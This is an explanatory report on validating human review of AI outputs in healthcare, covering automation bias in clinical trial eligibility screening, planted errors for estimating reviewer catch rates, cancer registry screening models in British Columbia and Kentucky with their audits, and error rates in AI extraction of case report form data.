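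Staff were 76% accurate with the AI and 71% accurate without it, according to *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, a summary by Parikh, one of the lead researchers. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the AI alone was less accurate than the staff. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combining people with AI brings gains when the people are better than the AI.

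The AI's effect varied widely around this average, depending on which fact staff were looking for. It raised accuracy on biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour, from 81% to 91%, but lowered accuracy on ECOG performance status, a score for how well a patient copes with daily life. According to Parikh, staff did worse with the AI than without it where it was badly wrong, and worse than the AI alone where it was right but they were sceptical. A single figure for the share of errors caught across a whole form would hide both problems.

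Staff spent about 37 minutes on each record with or without the AI. Parikh suggests that with it they spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work, which may have kept them from relying on it too much. The earlier example of registrars who read highlighted sentences in half the time relied on the assumption that they would notice just as much. This trial gives some reason to doubt that an organisation can save time and still have its reviewers notice as much.

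*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites another randomised comparison, by Guido and colleagues, that had the opposite result. Staff with AI were as accurate as staff alone but much faster, so it isn't clear which benefit to expect. Mendel.ai makes the AI used in the *Nature Communications* trial and paid for the trial, though the institute states that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

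### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a suggestion biases the reviewer, one remedy is to have them reach their own answer first, but the evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. The 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, which found that considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than handing the case from one to the other.

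Having reviewers judge first still helps in two ways. A coordinator who reads the doctor's notes before seeing the form can notice a side effect that the AI left out. Recording the reviewer's first answer also helps explain their mistakes. If they changed a right answer to match a wrong output, the AI misled them. If their first answer was already wrong, they need help with the task itself, as the lung pathologists often did.

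The disadvantage is that the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the AI saves little or no work. The method makes sense for highly critical fields and for a random sample of the rest, but an organisation that applied it to every output would usually have little reason to use the AI.

### Giving the reviewer something to check against

Linking each output to its source passage makes checking quicker, and people seem to check less when checking is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which users deferred to an AI more as its output became harder to verify.

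*Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification*, by Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, describes a system with such links. It reads papers about a drug's safety, answers screening questions about each one, and shows the reviewer its reasoning and the relevant passages. An experienced reviewer checked about 500 papers and disagreed with no more than 2% of the answers to any question. But the researchers treated the reviewer's decisions as correct, so the AI would have scored 100% for accuracy if the reviewer had accepted every answer without reading it. The study therefore shows that the reviewer mostly agreed with the AI, but doesn't show that the links helped to catch errors. The researchers also work for the company whose product they tested.

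A link has to open the whole document at the cited passage, because a passage can be accurate but misleading on its own. For example, a note from March may give a dose of 500 mg that a letter from May reduces. Links also don't help the reviewer find omissions, because only the entries the AI included have links.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, suggests a reason. Explanations were associated with better results when people also found out whether their answers were right, and with worse results when they didn't. Because the comparison is between different studies, it can't establish that the feedback caused the improvement. But it is plausible that people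 can learn to recognise bad explanations only if they find out when one has misled them.

Warnings about particular outputs look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them on 72 physicians with AI training, who assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

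The warnings depend on the other models detecting the error. If they all misread an unusual abbreviation in the same way, the light stays green and may make the reviewer less careful.

### Planting known errors

The researchers in these experiments knew where the errors were, so they could measure how people responded to them. An organisation can do the same by adding some errors to the outputs it sends for review. On a trial form, staff might change a dose, move a date or delete a side effect. They must record each planted error and correct any that the reviewer misses before anyone uses the data.

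For example, suppose staff plant 50 errors among 10,000 outputs and the reviewers find 40 of them, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If the reviewers also correct 160 real errors, there were probably about 160 / 0.8 = 200 real errors in total, and about 40 remain. The estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, which would leave about 20 to 80 real errors.

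Planted errors give a reliable estimate of the catch rate only if they are realistic. If staff plant only absurd values, they will overestimate the rate, because a dose of 50,000 mg is much easier to notice than one of 50 mg. The best planted errors are modeled on real ones found in earlier audits. Deleted entries are the most important to include, because a reviewer who works from the form will miss omissions.

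Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert and show them what they overlook, if they learn the results soon afterwards. This benefit is less certain, because the experiments above used planted errors to measure people, not to train them. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, though not where. Otherwise, they may see the planted errors as a trap, and some will start to reject correct outputs to be safe.

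### Workload and authority

A workload limit should be based on how long a careful check takes. If finding an entry's source and comparing the two takes 45 seconds, the coordinator who had two hours for 400 entries would need five hours.

When there isn't enough time to review every output carefully, it is usually better to review fewer. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check carefully, but only 30% when they rush. Carefully checking a random half of the outputs would then find 40% of all errors, compared with 30% from rushing through everything. Choosing the half where errors are most likely or most harmful improves the result further. The effect of haste will differ between tasks. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made mistakes worse but not more frequent.

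Reviewers also need the authority to change an output without asking permission. The sepsis study suggests that they should be able to edit it as well as accept or reject it, because many of the physicians' best decisions were adjustments to the AI's recommendation. If an interface only lets reviewers accept or reject, a reviewer who thinks an output is nearly right will probably accept it.

Giving reviewers more authority won't help if they use it to override correct outputs. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. It also reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The prescreening staff who distrusted correct findings may be an example. The organisation should therefore check a sample of the outputs that reviewers changed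 as well as those they approved.

### Human review as a control to validate

In drug development, companies have to show that the controls they rely on work. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, apply this principle to human review in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in clinical trials and other drug research. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Under *VITAL*, companies should rate a system's risk before they count any controls, including human review. They can then count review as lowering the risk only after testing it as part of the whole process.

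To rate an agent, the company scores how much it can do alone from 1 to 10, then multiplies the score by factors for how hard the agent's actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand and how much they could affect patients. For example, an agent that analyses how common a disease is and how doctors treat it scores 8 for autonomy. Its factor for an indirect effect on patients is 1.25 and its other factors are 1, so the total is 10, which counts as high risk. People approve the research question, the choice of patients, the analysis plan and the final report, but these approvals don't reduce the initial rating.

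Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. These conditions must hold at the stage where the review takes place. Someone who reads only the agent's final report may reject an absurd conclusion but can't tell that the agent left out half of the relevant patients at the start. If reviewers approve only the plan, they can't control what the agent does afterwards.

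The framework doesn't specify a minimum catch rate, but an organisation can work one out from the number of errors it is willing to accept:

minimum catch rate = 1 − acceptable errors / expected errors

If an organization expects 200 errors and can accept 40, its reviewers must catch at least 80%. It can test them with planted errors before the system goes live, and again whenever the model, the review screen or the workload changes.

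Where errors do little harm, a randomised comparison is more direct. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* describes a trial in which an AI triggered emails about clinical trials when it detected that a patient's cancer had progressed. A person reviewed the AI's finding before the email went out for only half of the patients in the email group, chosen at random. Comparing the two halves can show what the review adds. A hospital could not ethically test its redaction this way, because half of the letters would go out unchecked.

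VITAL's score is a product of ranks, so it looks more precise than it is. The paper describes the multipliers as illustrative, applies the framework to four hypothetical or representative uses, and doesn't test whether it leads to fewer errors. But the argument for validating human review doesn't depend on the scoring. If a company uses a reviewer's presence as a reason to accept a riskier AI, it needs evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

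### Signs that review is only nominal

Planted errors and repeat checks take effort, so it helps to know which ordinary records suggest that reviewers are approving outputs without checking them.

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers overrule almost nothing | They are missing errors, if an audit finds that the AI makes many more than they correct | Carelessness, if nobody has measured the AI's error rate |
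| Reviews are too short for anyone to read the output and its source | The reviewer did not compare the two | That longer reviews are careful |
| The reviewer never opens the source | They judged the output only by whether it looked plausible | That reviewers who open it read the right passage |
| The overrule rate stays the same after the AI gets worse | Reviewers are not responding to the extra errors | Why they miss them |
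| One reviewer overrules far less than colleagues with a similar mix of outputs | They apply different standards | Which of them is right |
| Reviewers miss many planted errors | Their catch rate for that kind of error is low | How well they catch kinds of error that nobody planted |

A near-zero overrule rate is most informative when the organisation knows roughly how often the AI is wrong. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, they should overrule about 1.6% of outputs. The chance that such a reviewer approves 300 outputs in a row is 0.984³⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If that happens, either the AI has improved or the reviewer has stopped checking. If only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the same reviewer has a 79% chance of approving 300 in a row, so a run of that length is very weak evidence that they have stopped checking.

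Review times are useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. Nobody can read a three-page letter in four seconds, but if the letter stays open for ten minutes, the reviewer may simply have stepped away. Automation bias can also affect long reviews, as it did for the prescreening staff, who spent about 37 minutes on each record. The appropriate minimum time depends on the task. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, and many improved on the AI's advice in that time.

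When several signs suggest that the reviewer is missing errors, a second person should redo a random sample of the approved cases from the source, without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. A cancer registry can audit its unflagged reports in the same way. If this reveals errors that the reviewer missed, the organisation should look at the workload and the review screen before blaming the reviewer, because a replacement with the same 18 seconds per entry would probably miss them too.

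## Screening pathology reports for a cancer registry

Laboratories in British Columbia send the provincial cancer registry a copy of every completed pathology report in real time, whether or not it mentions cancer. After the registry's initial exclusions, its rule-based software, eMaRC, flags possible reportable tumours, and two language models check the flagged reports. Registrars read only the reports that remain, so the software makes the decision on the others. The registry then assigns each report of a reportable tumour to one of 19 tumour groups, such as breast or lymphoma, for a registrar who knows that group to code the details.

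### What a missed report costs

If the software wrongly discards a report, the doctor who ordered the test still has the original, so the error will probably leave a cancer uncounted rather than undiagnosed. American officials also treat this kind of software as low-stakes. *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in the US health department's (HHS) list of its AI uses, classes the AI that American registries use as affecting neither people's rights nor their safety.

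When the software misses a report, the registry sometimes still counts the cancer from another pathology report or from hospital or death records, so the share of cancers that go uncounted should be lower than the share of reports missed. The studies below measure only missed reports.

According to BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research*, planners use registry counts to prepare enough staff and services for new patients, and to see whether screening programmes and treatments are working. For these purposes, a steady miss rate does less damage than a changing one. If a registry always misses 2% of cancers, its totals are slightly low but its trends are right. If a software update raised the miss rate from 2% to 15%, the count would fall by 13% even though just as many people had cancer, and planners might credit a prevention programme for the drop.

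Reading more reports can also harm the data by delaying its publication. British Columbia's registry used to have a two-year backlog, partly because its registrars had to weed out many false positives. A registry that reads every report may miss fewer cancers but publish its counts too late for planners to act on them.

### British Columbia's 2% limit

Gondara and colleagues report that registrars and engineers in British Columbia agreed on a model that would produce as few false positives as possible while keeping false negatives below 2%. The limit reflects the registrars' own accuracy, which the registry estimates at about 98%.

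eMaRC flags about 89,000 reportable reports a year for the registry, so the language models' 2% limit on missed reports allows up to 1,780 misses. eMaRC screens the reports first and misses up to 1% of the reportable ones, or about 900 a year. Together, the two filters could miss about 3% while each stays within its own limit.

In return, registrars have much less to read. In the illustrative example from the first section, review time falls from 1,400 minutes to 550. If the same proportions held for the 127,000 reports that eMaRC flags each year, the registry would save about 1,300 hours. Gondara and colleagues report a smaller saving of 900 hours from actual use.

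### Kentucky's choice of operating point

A limit on false negatives doesn't show whether reducing them further would be worthwhile. Kentucky's registry has published enough figures to work this out. Hands and colleagues trained three versions of a model and tested them on 418,166 reports, of which 154,580 were reportable and 263,586 were not. One version gave both classes equal weight during training. The other two used weights of 15:1 and 30:1 to make the model less likely to miss a reportable report.

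| Weighting | False negative rate | Reportable reports missed | False positive rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3,710 | 2.1% | 5,535 |
| 15:1 | 0.3% | 464 | 9.7% | 25,568 |
| 30:1 | 0.2% | 309 | 12.8% | 33,739 |

The counts in the table come from multiplying the published rates, which are rounded. For the 15:1 version, Hands and colleagues also give exact counts of 478 missed reports and 25,448 false positives.

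Moving from no weighting to 15:1 recovers about 3,246 reportable reports and adds about 20,033 false positives, or roughly six per recovered report. Moving from 15:1 to 30:1 recovers only about 155 more reports and adds 8,171 false positives, or about 53 per recovered report. If each report takes a minute to review, a registrar would spend about six minutes on false positives for each report recovered in the first move and nearly an hour in the second.

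Kentucky chose 15:1 because 30:1 exceeded its 10% limit on false positives. That limit reflects how much its staff can review, not how much a missed report matters. If the registry thought finding one more report was worth two hours of a registrar's time, it should have hired more registrars and chosen 30:1. For a registry that only publishes statistics, an hour per extra report seems too much, especially since the registry may learn of the same cancer from another source.

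The figure of 53 is much less certain than the figure of six because it depends on the small difference between two rounded rates. The true figure could be anywhere from about 33 to 92, but even the low end is more than five times the figure for the first move.

A better model can reduce both false negatives and false positives, unlike a change of weights. Kentucky had been using a model trained on reports from Seattle, where it was 98.6% accurate. On the Kentucky test set, the Seattle model missed 1% of the reportable reports and wrongly flagged 18.3% of the others. The 15:1 version, trained on Kentucky reports, had about 70% fewer false negatives and 47% fewer false positives. Hands and colleagues suggest that pathologists in the two places may word their diagnoses differently. A registry that buys a model from elsewhere should therefore test it on local reports before deciding how much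 its staff need to read.

### Wrong labels and rare cancers

All these rates compare the model with labels that are sometimes wrong. A single registrar had sorted the reports quickly, keeping any that might be reportable. To check the labels, two other registrars independently read 600 reports, half from each class, and a third settled their disagreements. They reclassified 62 of the 300 "reportable" reports as non-reportable, but only one of the 300 "non-reportable" reports as reportable.

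Hands and colleagues also read 30 of the 478 reports that the 15:1 version had missed, and found nothing reportable in 26 of them. This suggests that only about 64 of the 478 were real misses, although with such a small sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 147. It also makes the 30:1 version look worse, because if only four in 30 of the extra reports it recovers are really reportable, it adds about 400 false positives for each real one.

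However, the test could also have hidden some misses. About 210,000 of the "non-reportable" reports were given that label because the Seattle model had rejected them, without anyone reading them. If both models missed the same cancer, the test counted the second model's answer as correct. The registrars who checked the labels read 243 of these reports and found none that were reportable. By the rule of three, up to 1.2% of the group, or about 2,600 reports, could still be reportable. The actual false negative rate could therefore be well below the published 0.3% or well above it.

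The misses are also concentrated in rare cancers. The model missed about 0.01% of reports linked to breast cancers and 0.05% of those linked to lung cancers. Its highest miss rates were for uncommon sites such as the tongue, mouth and gum. The four real misses in the sample of 30 were rare cases, including a benign brain condition and a rare head and neck cancer.

A few missed reports can change a registry's trend for a rare cancer, while the same number would make no visible difference to the trend for breast cancer. An overall miss rate mostly reflects the common cancers, so a registry should measure the rate for each type and use a lower score threshold for sending a report to a registrar when it suggests a rare cancer. British Columbia tested its models for differences by sex and ethnicity, which it estimated from patients' names, and found little difference. Testing for differences by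 cancer type would be at least as useful.

### Flagging a report if either model does

British Columbia's registry misses fewer of the reports it needs by combining two models. If either one classifies a report as reportable, a registrar reads it. The models were trained on different medical texts. The registry gives one model the start of the diagnosis section and the other the passages that a third model has picked out as relevant.

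In a test on 10,000 reports from 2021, one model found 97% of the reportable reports and the other found 96%. Together they found 98%. The first model rejected 92% of the non-reportable reports and the second rejected 94%, but together they rejected only 90%, because the combined result includes both models' false positives.

At the registry's yearly volumes, using both models instead of only the first would find about 890 more reportable reports and add about 760 false positives. That is less than one false positive per additional report found, compared with six for Kentucky's first move. These estimates are rough because the rates are rounded to whole percentages, but adding a second model looks like a way to find more reports with relatively few extra false positives.

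The gain would be much larger if the models' mistakes were unrelated. Both models would then miss only 0.12% of the reportable reports (3% × 4%), but they both missed about 2%. The other model also missed about two-thirds of the reports that the better model missed. A report may be hard for both models because its wording is ambiguous or it describes a cancer that was rare in their training data.

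*Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions* (Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of the same rule in Newfoundland and Labrador. The models first decide whether a report describes cancer and then whether the cancer is reportable. British Columbia shared a model trained on its own reports, and Newfoundland and Labrador trained it further without sending any patient data out of the province. One model reads the checklist-like part of the report and the other reads the pathologist's own description, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

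At the first stage, the two models missed 48 and 54 of about 4,400 cancer reports when used separately, and 24 when combined. At the second, they missed 54 and 46 of about 3,500 reportable reports separately, and 33 when combined. A reportable report has to pass both stages, so the whole process would miss about 1.5% of them with the models combined.

The models' mistakes again overlapped heavily. They had 24 missed cancer reports in common, when they would probably have shared no more than one if their first-stage mistakes had been unrelated. The rule also made more work, because only 88% of the reports it flagged as cancer were cancer, compared with 91% for the more precise model. The pilot tested only one registry's past reports, and Simkin and colleagues call for further tests elsewhere.

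### Deferring uncertain reports in the United States

American registries use their AI model's confidence to decide which reports need a full review by a person. Many of these registries belong to SEER, a National Cancer Institute programme that collects cancer data from across the country. Besides screening reports, their AI codes details such as the tumour's location, its type and which side of the body it is on.

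According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New algorithm classifies US cancer reports 18× faster than traditional methods*, 12 SEER registries were using the AI, and 17.5% of reports met its 97% confidence threshold. Registrars checked only some of those reports. They fully reviewed the remaining 82.5%, using the AI's answer as a suggestion. Slides by Hanson and Hsu put the share of reports that the AI codes automatically at 23–27%, and later slides by Hanson (2024) put it at about 32%, or 270,000 reports. Both sets of slides give an accuracy of more than 98%.

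Registries set their threshold to reach the accuracy they want. Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, look for the rule that defers the fewest reports while meeting a target such as 97% accuracy. Their methods deferred fewer reports than the registries' existing method and did not require retraining the model. The results were harder to interpret for reports that differed from the training data, and those are the reports for which a registry most needs deferral to work.

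The share of reports that can be processed without human review depends on the task. Coding a tumour's location means choosing among 70 sites and 324 more detailed ones, so the AI's confidence is often low. There is less uncertainty with a narrower question, such as whether a patient's cancer has spread. *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* tested a model on that question using 60,471 reports from four SEER registries. The model's recall was 89.4% when it classified every report, and rose to 96.9% when it classified only the 72.9% with the highest confidence and deferred the rest.

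In that test, the model would have handled about 44,100 reports automatically and deferred 16,400 to people. Its recall rose to 96.9% because the hard reports were no longer counted, so recall for the whole process also depends on how well people review those. If reviewers had 90% recall on the deferred reports, overall recall would be roughly 95%. A person should also check a sample of the reports the model was sure of.

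British Columbia's cancer registry uses several criteria to decide which tumour-group assignments people should review. *ELM* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which six small language models vote on each report's group. The registry accepts their answer if at least five agree, unless it is one of four groups known to be difficult, such as skin cancer. A larger language model decides the remaining cases. Registrars then review the 15–20% of reports on which the small models disagreed, those in the difficult groups, and a random 5% of all reports.

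This reduced manual review by 60–70%, and quarterly audits found no more errors than when registrars did all the work. Gondara and colleagues also claim it saves 900 hours a year, but this seems too high, because they estimate that the whole task used to take 800–900 hours. A reduction of 60–70% would save about 480 to 630.

### How British Columbia audited its model

British Columbia's cancer registry used a more complicated screening model before it adopted its present pair. In tests, that model correctly classified 98% of reportable pathology reports and 90% of the others, which met the registry's standard. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) explains how the registry then compared the model with its own experts in actual use.

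The audit compared how the model and an expert classified the same reports, which the registry drew at random from those eMaRC had flagged. The expert had one minute per report and couldn't see any earlier classification, to prevent the anchoring described in the previous section.

Gondara and colleagues designed the comparison as an equivalence trial. The starting assumption in such a trial is that the model and the experts differ by at least some margin, and the model passes only if the data rule this out, which is harder with a small sample. In an ordinary test, the starting assumption is that there is no difference, so a model can pass simply because the sample is too small to show one.

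The number of reports to audit is

N = 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / δ)² × p × (1 − p)

Here δ is the largest acceptable difference in accuracy, and p is the experts' expected accuracy. α is the risk of passing a model that does differ from the experts by that much, and β is the risk of failing one that doesn't. The z values translate these risks into distances on the normal curve. The registry chose a margin of two percentage points, an expert accuracy of 98%, an α of 5% and a β of 2.5%. Both z values are then 1.96, so

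N = 2 × (3.92 / 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 1,506

At a minute each, 1,506 reports take about 25 hours to read. A margin of one point instead of two would require four times as many reports, about 6,024. If the experts were only 90% accurate, a two-point margin would require about 6,915.

The model correctly classified only 85% of reportable reports, well below the 98% the registry expected, and only 70% of non-reportable ones. At the registry's volume, a 15% miss rate would mean about 13,350 missed reports a year instead of 1,780.

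Gondara and colleagues found two main causes. The registry had tried to cover every type of non-reportable tumour in its training data, so rare types were far more common there than in real life. The test reports came from the same collection, so they had the same imbalance and didn't reveal the problem. The model was also too complicated. One part extracted features from the report, another used them to classify it, and a fixed cut-off then adjusted the result. The engineers had chosen the cut-off to reach the required accuracy on the skewed data, and it didn't suit real reports. The many steps also made the fault harder to find.

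BC Cancer describes an early model at the registry that also worked in steps, answering a series of questions that a registrar would ask. Experts helped write the questions, and the registry could introduce the model quickly because these experts had confidence in it. The model that failed the audit had a similar structure. Staff may trust a model because they understand how it should work, but the registry still needs to measure how often it is right.

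The registry replaced its training data with 40,000 reports drawn at random, of which 65% were reportable, the same share as in the real flow of reports. It also replaced the model with the simpler design, in which either of two models can flag a report. On 30,400 test reports from 2021 to 2023, the new design correctly classified 98% of reportable reports and 92% of the others. A second audit then found that it performed as well in use as in the tests, and within two points of the experts.

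Experts have other work, so the registry now divides the audit into twelve monthly instalments. Each has about 126 reports and takes about two hours. Around 84 of these should be reportable, and a model with 98% recall would miss one or two of them. The failed model would have missed about 13, so one month's audit would have exposed it. A fall in recall from 98% to 96% would add fewer than two misses a month, which could easily be chance, so it would become clear only over many months. The yearly total can also hide a recent decline, because if the model gets worse in October, only three of the twelve months will show it.

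### What the audit could not detect

The audit sampled only reports that eMaRC had flagged, so it couldn't detect any cancers missed among the roughly 443,000 reports a year that eMaRC doesn't flag. The published figures for eMaRC don't establish how many it misses. Gondara and colleagues put its false negatives below 1%, while BC Cancer states that it was detecting every reportable cancer that pathology had diagnosed.

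A second sample could test this. If eMaRC misses 1% of reportable reports, about one in 490 of its unflagged reports is reportable. Suppose the registry checked 1,506 unflagged reports, the same number as in its existing audit, and found none that were reportable. By the rule of three, the true share would then probably be no higher than one in 500, which is just low enough to support the claim.

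The formula also assumes two independent samples, but the experts and the model read the same reports, so the sample size needed depends on how often they disagree. If each is wrong about 2% of reports and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 3.9% of the time, and the formula gives the right answer. If they make half their mistakes on the same reports, they disagree only 2% of the time, and about 770 reports would be enough. This assumption probably made the audit larger than necessary, which wastes some of the experts' time but doesn't make the result less safe.

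The sample may also be too small because only about two-thirds of the 1,506 reports are reportable, and the registry cares most about the model's accuracy on these. To get 1,506 reportable reports, the registry would need to audit about 2,200 to 2,300 in total.

A harder problem is that the audit treats the expert's answer as correct. An expert who has a minute per report will make some mistakes, and the audit will count the model as wrong when it gets those reports right. When Kentucky checked its labels, one registrar classified 247 of 600 reports as reportable and another classified 219 of the same reports, although both followed the same guidelines and had instructions to read every report in full. They must have disagreed on at least 28 reports, or nearly 5%, which is more than twice British Columbia's margin. Using a second reader and having a third settle disagreements, as Kentucky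 did, would make the audit more reliable. To save time, the second reader could check only the reports on which the model and the first expert disagree, plus a few on which they agree.

Finally, an audit can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. When Hands and colleagues reran the unchanged Seattle model on about 210,000 reports that it had previously rejected, it flagged nearly 3,800 of them (1.8%). The software that extracts the text from laboratory messages had since changed, so the model received slightly different text. A registry should therefore repeat at least part of its audit after any change to the software around the model, and whenever a laboratory changes the format of its reports.

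### Which reports need a person

The table uses published rates to estimate what each group of reports in British Columbia contains. It applies the 2021 test results to a year's reports, along with the earlier estimate that eMaRC misses at most 1%.

| Group | Reports a year | Reportable reports among them | Share reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both language models flag it | 86,000 | 84,500 | 98% |
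| Only one model flags it | 5,000 | 2,700 | About half |
| eMaRC flags it, but neither model does | 36,000 | 1,800 | About 5% |
| eMaRC does not flag it | 443,000 | Up to 900 | Up to 0.2% |

When both models flag a report, a registrar has to open it anyway to code the cancer and link it to the patient. The registrar can discard the few false positives at that point, so a separate check beforehand would add little.

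Reports that only one model flags deserve the most careful reading. About half are reportable, so disagreement between the models identifies cases that are hard to classify. Reading all of these reports, only about 5,000 a year, would take 83 hours at a minute each. Even two or three minutes each would be reasonable.

The decision is hardest for the 36,000 reports that eMaRC flags and both models reject. A registrar would have to read about 20 to find one that is reportable. That is more than the six false positives per report that Kentucky accepted and fewer than the 53 it refused. Reading them all would take 600 hours a year and cancel much of what the registry gained from the models.

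It makes more sense to read the screened-out reports where a miss is most likely or would matter most, including those that scored just below the cut-off, mention a rare cancer, or come from a laboratory that is new or has changed its format. The registry's software could first set aside reports on patients whose cancer is already on record, because missing another report on the same tumour wouldn't change the count. Reading a random sample of the rest would show whether this selection misses too many cancers.

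Reviewing all 443,000 reports that eMaRC doesn't flag would take about 7,400 hours and find at most 900 reportable ones, or one for every eight hours of reading. Reviewing a random sample is enough here, as long as the registry does it.

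## Extracting data for case report forms

A woman in a drug trial tells the nurse at a clinic visit that she has felt sick since Tuesday, and the nurse writes this in the notes. The note is the source record, where the fact first appears. A coordinator at the hospital fills in the case report form ("nausea, mild, began 3 March"), or an AI fills it in and the coordinator confirms it. The form goes into the database of the sponsor, the company or institution that runs the trial. Software checks for gaps and impossible values and sends queries back to the hospital. When the queries are settled, the sponsor closes the database to edits. The statisticians then learn who took which treatment and count the cases of nausea in each group.

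Long before AI, trials had other checks on this path, including source data verification, in which a monitor compares the entries on the form with the source record. The monitor works for the sponsor and has no part in running the trial at that hospital. This check finds wrong entries, but it won't find nausea that nobody entered unless the monitor also reads the notes for missing facts. It can't correct a note that was wrong from the start.

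The investigator, the doctor who leads the trial at the hospital, also has to review and endorse the data at agreed milestones, such as an interim analysis. If the hospital has 30 participants with eight visits each and ten fields per form, one signature covers 2,400 entries, too many to compare with the notes in one sitting. Signing makes the investigator answerable for the data, and they may notice an odd pattern in one participant's results, but the review is a weak check on any single entry.

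### What ICH E6(R3) says about checking

The international standard for running clinical trials is the good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency publishes the current version as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). According to the agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, the main part took effect in the EU in July 2025, and an annex on less traditional trials, including those that use data from ordinary care, will take effect in January 2027. FDA released its final guidance on the new version in September 2025 (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*).

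The guideline calls for checks proportionate to the risks to participants and the importance of the data. Sponsors should consider how likely a problem is, whether anyone would detect it, and how it would affect participants and the results. This resembles the four-factor rating described earlier but adds the likelihood of a problem.

A monitor may check a sample of the entries against the source data and should adjust the sample size if earlier checks reveal problems. The sponsor's monitoring plan also has to identify the more critical data, and monitors should verify that these agree with the source. The guideline makes the amount of verification for hand-copied data depend on how critical the data are, and the same reasoning holds when an AI does the copying.

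The guideline also advises against unnecessary copying. If a laboratory's computer can send a test result straight to the trial database, an AI doesn't need to extract it from a letter.

After the statisticians learn who took which treatment, ICH E6(R3) allows changes to the data only in exceptional circumstances, and the investigator has to authorise them. A review that finishes after this point is therefore of little use.

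ICH E6(R3) leaves the sponsor to decide which fields are critical and how large the samples should be. To make those choices when an AI extracts the data, the sponsor needs to know how often the AI gets each field wrong.

### How error rates differ between fields

Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, tested three language models on 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Each model filled in 185 fields per report. The best one got 86.0% right, while a research assistant working by hand got 98.4%. On average, the model got about 26 fields wrong per report and the assistant got about three wrong. The model was also less consistent, and on a few reports it got more than a third of the fields wrong.

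The assistant rarely misread a report. Most of its errors were in how it entered the data on the form, such as putting a nodule's three measurements together instead of in three separate fields. It did best on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), and worse on free text (80.0%) and fields with set categories (77.3%), where it had to recognise, for example, that a report ruled a finding out. The figures by type would give an overall accuracy of only about 78%, so they are a better guide to which fields are hard than to how often the assistant gets them wrong.

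Li and colleagues conclude that software should check dates and numbers while people review the fields that need interpretation. The case for this division is that simple rules can catch many errors in dates and numbers, while a wrong category usually looks like a valid entry. The model's accuracy on dates is not a reason for it, because that was still slightly below the assistant's overall accuracy. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most raised average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change compared with the variation between reports.

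The form of the question also affects accuracy. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients with lung disease. Seven models did about as well as individual specialists, who agreed with their group's consensus 96.2% of the time. Two of those seven also had to choose the type of disease from several categories, and were less accurate (91.1% and 88.0%). A trial that can split a complicated field into yes-or-no questions may therefore have fewer errors to find.

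### A model can pass the test and still miss a quarter of metastases

Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, compared five models with people on 300 German-language scan reports from a Swiss hospital. A model passed their non-inferiority test if the data ruled out that it was more than five percentage points worse than people.

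| Task | People | Best model | Difference (90% confidence interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the cancer had spread to each part of the body | 98.4% | 97.6% | −0.8 points (−1.3 to −0.3) | Passed |
| How the cancer had responded to treatment | 86.0% | 78.3% | −7.7 points (−11.6 to −3.8) | Failed |

All five models passed the first task and failed the second. The second task matters more for many cancer trials, because their main result depends on whether tumours shrink or grow. It is also difficult for people. Two human coders reading the same report agreed only 76.2% of the time.

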